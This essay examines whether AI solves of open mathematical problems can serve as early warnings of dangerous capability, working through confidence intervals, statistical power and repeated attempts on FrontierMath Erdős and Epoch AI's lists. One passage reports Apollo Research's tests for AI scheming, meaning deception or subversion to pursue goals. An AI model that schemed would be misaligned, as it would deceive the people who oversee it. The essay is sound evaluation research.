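# Solved Open Problems as Early Warnings of AI Capability: Why Single Solves Say Little and How to Get a Stronger Signal

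## Open problems as tests of AI, and what an early warning needs

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered yet. Mathematics has thousands of them, many on public lists, and since 2025 AI developers and outside evaluators have been using them to test AI systems. A system that answers one has done something no person had managed, so such answers might also serve as an early warning that AI systems are getting close to abilities that could do serious harm. Whether they can depends a good deal on what an early warning has to do.

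### What an early warning has to do

Suppose an AI company plans to guard its models much more tightly once they can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. New security takes months to put in place, so the company wants an early-warning task, a test whose result changes some months before a model gains that ability. Google DeepMind (2024) adopted such tests under the name "early warning evaluations" and committed to running them often enough to have notice before a model reached a "Critical Capability Level", at which it could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of the same policy, adds "alert thresholds", which should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the resulting margin a "safety buffer", and may test more often or move the alert if progress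 becomes fast enough to use up the buffer.

Even frequent tests for a dangerous ability may detect it only after a system has acquired it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows this with a simple mathematical model. The model places danger on a single scale and defines the evaluator's estimate as the highest level that any test has caught the system reaching, which is a lower bound because tests miss things. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, the chance that they have detected a system at distance d past a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd). This chance is zero at the moment of crossing, so detection can only come afterwards, and it comes later when the tests are less sensitive. An evaluator who wants advance notice has to set the alarm at a lower level or watch another signal that tends to move first.

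Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defines three measures for judging such a signal. Lead time is the gap between the alarm and the arrival of the ability. A miss is an arrival without any alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often the alarm sounds in cases where the ability never arrives. Howe trained 30 small language models, identical except for the random numbers used in training, and recorded when each one learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying. Two signals put the 30 arrival times in almost exactly the right order, but their lead times differed greatly. The training loss, the model's running prediction error, gave a median lead time of only 50 training steps. An internal component that forms before the ability gave 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Howe calls the 50-step signal a nowcast because it mostly detects the change while it is happening.

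When Howe changed the training data so that the component was useful for other purposes, it set off a false alarm in all ten models that could never acquire the copying ability.

Howe's models are tiny, and the evidence from full-sized ones is less encouraging. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, built tests to give early notice of scheming, meaning an AI system's use of deception or subversion to pursue its goals. Later that year it built tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. The easy versions of the early tests were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard versions were useless or misleading. Apollo Research attributes this to the design of the hard versions, which typically required one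 unexpected insight. In one task the model had to write an email containing a certain word while a filter blocked that word. Without a hint, even very capable models often never checked for a filter, and scored zero. This is a concern for using open problems as an early warning, since many of them also depend on a single idea.

The absence of a warning is also little reassurance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

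### Why open problems attract evaluators

Ordinary tests of AI become too easy as systems improve. Systems now routinely solve over 99% of MiniF2F, a well-known set of high-school-level problems, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a much harder collection of mathematical statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Answers to published tests also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Open problems initially avoid both weaknesses. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled a test from 68 unsolved conjectures, nearly all posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and point out that the literature contains no complete solution for a model to reproduce.

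The protection is imperfect. *Formal Conjectures* fixed a test list of 100 problems, and three of them turned out to have answers in the literature already. And once someone publishes a solution, later systems can learn it.

Open problems also allow a comparison with human experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked the professional mathematicians who contributed open problems to its *FrontierMath* collection how many people had seriously attempted each one. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100. They also guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would need, working full time, for an even chance of success. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The mathematicians warned that the guesses might be no better than noise, but even the shortest is far longer than an exam question takes.

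### How a machine checks the answer

Open problems have no answer key, and expert referees are slow and make mistakes, so evaluators have looked for problems that a computer can grade.

One method uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. *Interlude*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook, gives a very small example. The programmer states that 1 + 1 = 2 and gives as proof the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, meaning that both sides are the same. Lean computes the left side, finds that it matches the right, and accepts the proof. If the programmer uses "rfl" to prove that 1 + 1 = 15, Lean rejects it with an error message. An open problem works the same way, but the proof is far longer. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean and leaves the proof blank, and the AI system has to fill it in with steps that all pass Lean's check.

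Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. They also run each submission through Comparator, a program that confirms that the system has proved the exact statement it was given, without extra assumptions. The weak point is the statement itself, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong question. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have had to fix 291 statements that did not capture what mathematicians meant.

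The other method suits problems that ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its modern form from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to take a point (x, y, z) to another point. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original, so no two points can land in the same place.

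In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5, that breaks the rule. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) shows that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check part of this by hand. The map's third formula, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints with the other two, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the first point x is 0, so every term vanishes. At the second, the formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The rest is similar arithmetic. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

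Checking objects works for fewer problems than checking proofs, because most open problems ask for a general argument rather than an object that a program could inspect. The program can also only confirm that a submitted object has the right properties, so if no such object exists, no system can ever pass the test. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI expects 10–40% of the problems in its collection to be unsolvable for this reason.

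Both methods return only a yes or a no. A Lean proof missing one step in a thousand fails just as an empty file does, because Lean checks only whether the whole proof holds. A map with a constant determinant, however ingenious, refutes nothing unless it sends two points to the same place. This strictness makes a yes trustworthy, but it also means that very different attempts get the same no. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a system may find a correct argument, fail to write it out in Lean, and get no credit. A system also gets no credit for proving that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often regard that result as the definitive word on the conjecture.

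### Solve rates, confidence intervals and power

A solve is an accepted proof or disproof, or an accepted object of the kind the problem asks for. Any other result counts as a failure. An attempt is one run of one AI system on one problem under a stated budget. The solve rate is the share of problems in a stated set that the system solves under that budget. A system that solves 5 of 50 problems has an observed solve rate of 10%.

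Some of that 10% is luck. For comparison, a fair coin fairly often lands heads at least 7 times in 10 tosses, so 7 heads is weak evidence that a coin's true rate of heads is 70%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the count at a stated level of confidence. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, the standard 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%, which rules out very little. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, it runs from about 60% to 79%, so a fair coin is no longer a good explanation.

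Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For example, a player suspects that a die has been loaded to show a six one time in three, twice as often as a fair die. The player decides to roll it 12 times and object if at least five rolls are sixes. A fair die would produce that many sixes only about 4% of the time, and the loaded die would do so about 37% of the time. The test's power is therefore about 37%, so the player will usually fail to detect a loaded die. With 60 rolls and a threshold of 16 sixes, the risk of accusing a fair die is still under 5%, and the power rises to about 89%.

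Differences between models are much harder to detect when the event being measured is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that if one model misbehaves in 1% of safety tests, an evaluator needs about 3,679 test prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that another model misbehaves half as often. By comparison, FrontierMath Erdős has 68 problems.

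Open problems also vary widely in difficulty, and one idea may solve several of them. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven. Several solves can therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

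### From a handful of solves to hundreds

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI could point only to "glimmers", a few Erdős problems that AI systems had solved but whose importance was hard to judge. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The Jacobian counterexample followed in July. On August 1, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. By October, OpenAI had released papers on 372 open problems and classed 63% of them as fully solved, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

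Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the major AI results up to July an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. It is harder to tell from announcements how often AI can do this, because developers tend to announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance and reported every result, and the best of the five systems they tested solved two of the 68 problems. AI still usually fails on the hardest problems and occasionally succeeds. Evaluators have to use these rare successes to estimate how fast ability is rising and whether a dangerous capability is months or years away.

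## What zero, one or two solves can establish

A few solves can bear on three questions: whether an AI system can ever do this kind of work, how often it succeeds, and how fast its success rate is rising. The third matters most for early warning and is the hardest to answer from a small count. For example, in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026, one model solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none.

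### The first run of FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built the test because most of the earlier evidence came from announcements. They cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that developers often leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

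Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 still open, he chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no human guidance or internet access, but they could use Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

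The successful model was a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It proved Problem 126, which concerns how many different prime factors must appear among the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. That took 16 hours and cost $247. It also disproved Problem 74, which concerns networks that are very close to being colourable with two colours, in 15 hours for $218. Its other 66 attempts ran out of budget, as did all 272 attempts by the other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

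Astra nearly scored three. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half Astra's actual prices. As a result, Astra's failed attempts really cost $545–572 each. Once the actual prices were known, Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a disproof of Problem 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. The same run would have scored zero with a limit of $200 and three with a limit of $405, if Astra had worked the same way. It might not have, because it had access to its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly.

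### What one solve proves

A single accepted solve shows that a system can solve an open problem, because a system with no chance of finding a proof will never submit one that Lean accepts, however many times it tries. This assumes that the Lean statement is correct and that the solution was not in the training data. The training data was not a risk here because all 68 problems were still open in August 2026.

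According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Most of those solutions came from AI companies that had disclosed little about their methods. The new evidence showed that a model could solve such a problem alone, for a few hundred dollars, under rules that outsiders can inspect.

A solve proves much less about other problems. Astra failed on 66 of the 68, and nothing about Problem 126 indicates which of them it might solve next. The solved problem may also have been easier than it looked. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that everyone may have missed a small tweak to existing methods that solves even a famously difficult problem.

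### What no solves rule out

The other four models scored 0%, but their true solve rates may well be higher. Suppose a model has a true solve rate p, and that its results on different problems are independent. Its chance of failing on one problem is 1 − p, so its chance of failing on all n problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance equal to 5%:

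(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors may know it as Hanley's rule, after a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If a surgeon has done 68 operations without a certain complication, the risk of that complication could still be about 3/68, or 4.4%.

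The exact limit for 68 failures is 4.3%, which is higher than the 2.9% Astra scored. A model with a true solve rate of 3% on such problems would still score zero about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 1% would score zero about half the time.

Assuming the worst and crediting each of the four models with a rate of 4.3% would make Astra's 2.9% look like a decline, so an evaluator watching for a rise would miss it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such attempts to be conservative can backfire when someone uses the upper limit in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a judgement of how plausible each rate was before the test) and updates it with the results.

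When there are no successes, the estimated solve rate depends heavily on the prior. Two of the most common priors meant to be neutral give expected rates of 1.4% and 0.7% after 68 failures. The data are too few to distinguish between these rates, so an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the model's results on easier problems.

### How often: the range around two solves

Two solves out of 68 give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for a model's true solve rate. A model at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of solving two or more problems, and a model at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of solving two or fewer. One solve would give an interval of 0.04% to 7.9%, and three would give 0.9% to 12.4%. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between one solve and three provides little information about a model's true rate.

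Anything calculated from the rate is also uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solve costs roughly $10,000, because each attempt costs up to $300 and about 3% succeed. Replacing 3% with the two ends of the interval gives a range from about $3,000 to more than $80,000. The data do support the more modest description in Epoch AI's announcement, which calls AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon", since they rule out a true rate of 30%, for example.

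Many AI evaluations use a simpler error bar that works badly for counts this small. It is based on the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed solve rate used for p. For two solves out of 68, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from −1.1% to 7.0%, which includes impossible negative solve rates. With no solves, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed. Epoch AI uses error bars of one standard error on the benchmark's web page, so by this formula the four models with no solves would have error bars of zero width.

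Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the intervals fail far more often when successes are rare. If a model solves 1% of problems, about half of all 68-problem tests will produce no solves, and in every one of those the simple interval will wrongly exclude 1%.

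Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works much better in small samples. They consider the exact interval a little too wide. The choice hardly matters for Astra, whose Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 10.1%.

All of these intervals are calculated as if the 68 problems were independent draws from a larger set of similar ones. But Bloom picked them by hand, and calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". The results therefore apply at best to problems that someone with similar tastes would pick.

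The 68 conjectures are also not fully independent, because they cover only 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a conjecture for each. A proof of one would disprove the other two, so it could add three solves to a model's score, which is more than Astra's total.

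Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much related problems can add to the uncertainty, using school-level mathematics questions generated from templates. A model's score on 100 questions typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when the questions came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

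The standard correction divides the number of problems by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the 68 conjectures fell into groups of seven with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor would be 1.6, so the test would be about as informative as one with 42 unrelated problems, and the upper limit after no solves would rise from 4.3% to about 7%. Erdős problems on the same topic are surely less alike than questions from one template, but even a weak correlation raises the limit noticeably.

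### Comparing two solves with none

Astra is probably better than the other models, but the counts alone are weak evidence for this.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made 68 attempts each, and Astra produced the only two solves. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, that two equally good models would split two solves at least this unevenly by luck. If the models were equally good, each solve was equally likely to come from any of the 136 attempts, so the chance that both came from Astra's 68 is 68/136 × 67/135, or about 25%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with both solves from GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the p-value about 0.5. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

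The two models attempted the same problems, so a paired test is more suitable. McNemar's test ignores problems that both models solved or both failed, because those don't favour either model. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is equally likely to have been solved by either one. Astra solved both of the remaining problems, which has a probability of 1/4 under that assumption. Doubling this for a two-sided test again gives a p-value of 0.5.

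By the same arithmetic, a new model would need six solves that the old one lacks, with none the other way round, to meet the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Six to none gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03, while five to none gives 2/32, or 0.0625. If the old model had one solve that the new one lacked, the new model would need eight.

A model with a true solve rate of 6%, twice Astra's observed rate, would have only about a 22% chance of reaching six solves on this list. An 80% chance would require a true rate of about 11%. So the list is large enough to detect a dramatic jump from a model that solves nothing, but it would usually miss a doubling of the solve rate.

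Astra beat four models rather than one, which strengthens the case somewhat. If all five were equally good, each solve would be equally likely to come from any of them, and the chance that both came from Astra would be 1 in 25. That figure applies only if someone had singled out Astra before seeing the results, perhaps because it was the newest. Otherwise, the relevant figure is the chance that both came from the same model, whichever it was, which is 1 in 5. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra solved both problems every time in further attempts, so it was not just lucky on those two. This makes a real difference between the models more likely, but it does not measure how large the difference is across problems of this kind.

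### How fast: the number of problems needed

To measure how fast ability is rising, an evaluator has to estimate the ratio of the new model's solve rate to the old model's. If the new model has two solves and the old model has none, an approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.2 to infinity. The new model's solve rate could be far higher than the old model's, or only a fifth of it.

A larger test would narrow this down. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. A standard approximation for the number of problems each model must attempt is:

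n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 combines the significance level and the power. For a rise from 3% to 6%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0291 + 0.0564 = 0.0855. Dividing this by 0.03² (0.0009) gives 95, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 750 problems. The table below shows the same calculation for three doublings. The last column assumes every attempt uses the full $300.

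| Rise in solve rate | Problems per model | Expected solves, old and new model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 | $690,000 |
| 3% to 6% | about 750 | 23 and 45 | $225,000 |
| 15% to 30% | about 120 | 18 and 36 | $36,000 |

In all three rows, an evaluator needs roughly 20 solves from the old model and 40 from the new one to detect a doubling reliably, whatever the starting rate. On very hard problems, collecting that many takes thousands of attempts. Bloom's website had too few open problems even for the middle row, since only 652 remained when the test was made.

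Giving both models the same problems can reduce the number of problems needed. In the most favourable case, the new model solves everything the old one solved and more. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% would then take about 260 problems instead of 750, because the evaluator only needs enough new solves to pass McNemar's test. That is still nearly four times as many problems as FrontierMath Erdős contains. The reduction is smaller if the new model fails on problems that the old one solved.

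A test this small will often produce the same score whether there has been a doubling or no change, so a non-significant result does not show that nothing has changed.

### Why a solve is surprising but the average attempt is not

Solves are informative in the sense that they are surprising. Information theory measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a solve carries 6.6 bits, about as much as correctly calling six or seven coin tosses in a row. A failure carries only 0.015 bits because it was 99% likely.

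Before the attempt, the evaluator does not know which outcome will occur. The expected information is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.015 ≈ 0.08 bits

An evaluator would need about 12 such attempts to learn as much as from one problem that the model had an even chance of solving. All 68 attempts together would provide about 5.5 bits of information. This is an upper limit on what the evaluator can learn about the model's ability, because much of the surprise in any single result comes from luck.

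How strong a solve is as evidence also depends on the question. If an evaluator is unsure whether a model can solve such problems at all, one solve proves that it can, but no number of failures can prove that it can't. If the evaluator is instead unsure whether the model's solve rate is 1% or 2%, a solve doubles the odds in favour of 2%, because it is twice as likely at that rate. A failure is almost equally likely at either rate, so it takes about 68 failures to cancel out one solve.

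Although a count treats all solves alike, solving a famous problem should count for more than solving several obscure ones if people had good reason to think it was hard. A solve that seemed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10 bits of surprise. But the surprise may be due more to a misjudged problem than to the AI system's ability. If a short, ordinary argument turns out to be enough, experts may decide that they had overestimated the difficulty, and the solve becomes weaker evidence of a new ability. This has already happened on Epoch AI's other list of open problems.

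### How a new label changes a small count

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of problems whose answers a computer program can check. Epoch AI meant it to provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, a stable set of problems against which to count successes. The first AI solve came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was about hypergraphs and was in the lowest of the list's four tiers of importance. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time.

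On July 31, Epoch AI removed that problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. The decision was reasonable for that one problem, but it also erased the only AI solve recorded by that point in the spring. Epoch AI had tried to prevent such revisions. According to its guidelines, it chose the lower tier whenever two seemed plausible, because downgrading a problem after someone had solved it would be disappointing.

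On the same day, Epoch AI removed two more problems, one about knots and one about surfaces, because their checking programs could not reliably recognize a correct solution. A model might have found a valid answer and still failed the check, so every failure recorded on those two problems was uninformative.

Credit has been harder to assign. One of the list's problems asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. In the 1980s, mathematicians had found matching polynomials for the other 25 sporadic groups, a family of exceptional symmetry structures. In *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI rated a solution as a major advance and guessed that an expert would need 3–12 months. Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found the polynomial with help from several Claude and ChatGPT models. They write in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* that the human team made the key strategic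 decisions, while AI greatly sped up the computations.

On August 11, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. At the time, it credited AI with a solve only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and one of the mathematicians had said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning was "not clear".

The next day Epoch AI made the opposite decision about another problem. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the problem asked for one with 668 rows. Levent Alpöge announced a solution on social media. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) recounts that the post said "humans have found" the matrix and credited Claude alongside three people. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI and said it would revise the label if the humans turned out to have contributed significantly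 to the main ideas.

On September 16, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It relabelled several problems and suggested that anyone who needs a simple human/AI split should count the new category as AI.

These two August results could add zero, one or two solves to AI's total, depending on how they are credited. Under the labels of August 12, the total rises by one. If the Hadamard team had reported a large human contribution, it would not have risen at all. An evaluator who treats the M23 result as a collaboration and follows Epoch AI's later advice would count two. The models' abilities are the same in each case, but a chart of AI solves could show no progress or a doubling.

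Epoch AI records these changes openly and gives a reason for each, so a careful reader can correct for them. Missing failures are harder to correct for. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on June 27, retires each problem once someone solves it, and does not publish percentage scores. These choices suit a list meant to highlight new mathematics, but they make it hard to calculate a solve rate or compare models. FrontierMath Erdős does include failures in its score, but it has so few solves that excluding one disproof, the $405 solution to Problem 1, lowered Astra's result by a third. In a test with 200 solves, excluding one would have lowered the total by half a percent.

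## Repeated attempts and larger budgets on the same problem

A single attempt at an open problem either succeeds or fails. If a model solves the same problem in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, which a later model might raise to 50% or 80%. Repeated attempts can therefore turn a pass-or-fail test into a graded one, at least for problems that the model sometimes solves. But the model has never solved most of the hardest problems. Its observed rate on those stays at zero, and researchers can only estimate the true rate by making assumptions.

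### The chance of at least one solve

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one solve, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, if p = 10%, pass@10 is 65%. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the set, which is the expected share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts at each.

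The evaluator does not know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives answers that are too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a better estimator, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. The evaluator makes n attempts, counts the c solves, and works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include at least one solve:

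estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model solves a problem in two of four attempts, only one of the six possible pairs of attempts consists of two failures. The estimated pass@2 is therefore 5/6, or 83%, while the simple formula would give 75%. The estimator is unbiased, so it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times. It needs at least k attempts, so four attempts give no direct estimate of pass@10.

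### GPT-6 Astra's extra attempts

In the scored run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each problem and solved two of the 68. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it further attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent software. The table combines these attempts with the scored run.

| Problem | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
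| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved none of the other 63 problems. It completed two to five attempts at 56 of them, 172 attempts in all. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the scored run.

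Astra's score of 3% is an average, and hardly any individual problem has a solve rate close to it. If Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, it would solve a given problem six times out of six with probability 0.03⁶, or about one in 1.4 billion. Even with six attempts at each of the 68 problems, the chance of this happening at least once would be about one in 20 million. A couple of the problems were evidently fairly easy for Astra, and most were very hard or impossible.

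Some of the repeated solves used different arguments. After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

Most of the individual rates are still very uncertain. Six solves in six attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%, while one solve in three gives 0.8% to 91%. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The failures were also a poor predictor of which problems would stay open. By October 29, according to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had not, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

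Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating the results of the extra attempts as a benchmark score. Budgets, software and the number of attempts all varied, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the increase from two solved problems to five. Larger budgets probably mattered more than repetition, since all four solves of problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original $300 limit. An evaluator comparing another model with Astra's five solved problems would have to give that model the same mix of attempts.

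### Why ten attempts are worth less than ten problems

Attempts are often easier to add than problems, because an evaluator can always buy another run. But repeated runs leave one large source of uncertainty untouched. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources. If an evaluator makes N attempts at each of M problems, the variance of the average solve rate (the square of its standard error) is:

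variance = [τ² + (average of p(1 − p)) / N] / M

The first term, τ², measures how much the true success rates differ from problem to problem. The second measures chance variation between attempts on the same problem. More attempts per problem shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both.

Astra's results allow a rough estimate of how much repeated attempts help. If each problem's true solve rate equals its observed rate, which is zero for the 63 unsolved problems, differences between problems account for about three quarters of the variance at one attempt each. The standard error is then 2.6 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of the 68 problems would reduce it only to 2.3 points, while one attempt at each of 680 problems would reduce it to 0.8. The 680 attempts at the same 68 problems would therefore give about as much precision as single attempts at 86 problems.

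This applies when the evaluator wants to know how a model would do on other problems of the same kind. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, an evaluator who only cares about the listed problems can make the uncertainty as small as they like by adding attempts, which could be useful for tracking progress. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise in success rate from one in three to two in three on a single problem takes about 31 attempts per model, or roughly $9,400 at $300 each. Detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% across a set took about 750 problems. But a model may improve on one problem because it has learned one relevant technique, and be no better at anything else.

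Repeated attempts also help distinguish greater reliability from a new ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 hard problems with known answers. GPT-5 solved 29% on a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. If a later model scored 46% on a single run by solving those same problems, it would mostly be more reliable. Solving many problems that no earlier model had ever solved would be stronger evidence of a new ability. Occasional solves can therefore show which problems a later model may solve routinely.

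### What larger budgets add

An evaluator can also spend more on each attempt. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) measured the effect on a set of mostly obscure conjectures about whole-number sequences. For each model, it plotted the share of conjectures solved against the amount spent by the time of each solve, so a single run with a $200 limit also gives an estimate for every lower limit. Solve rates rose by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. The estimates for lower limits are imperfect because the models, like Astra, knew their budgets and could pace their spending.

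If this pattern holds, going from $20 to $200 per conjecture would gain about ten points, and the next ten would take $2,000. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and if two models are tested at different budgets, their scores may differ only because the evaluator spent more on one.

The cost of a solve is a graded measure that can change while the number of solves stays the same. Astra's only solve of problem 571 cost $617, so a test with a $300 limit would have recorded a failure. If the cost halved every six months, the solve would come within the limit after about six months. An evaluator who had run only $300 attempts would see a failure and then a success without warning, whereas one who had paid for the more expensive attempt would have known to expect it.

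The cost of solving a problem can also fall after a model has already solved it. Astra's six solves of problem 74 cost $159 on average. If a later model solved it for $20, the score under a $300 limit would not change, but the lower cost would still suggest progress. It might also reflect a price cut, so an evaluator should also record how much text the model processed and how long it worked.

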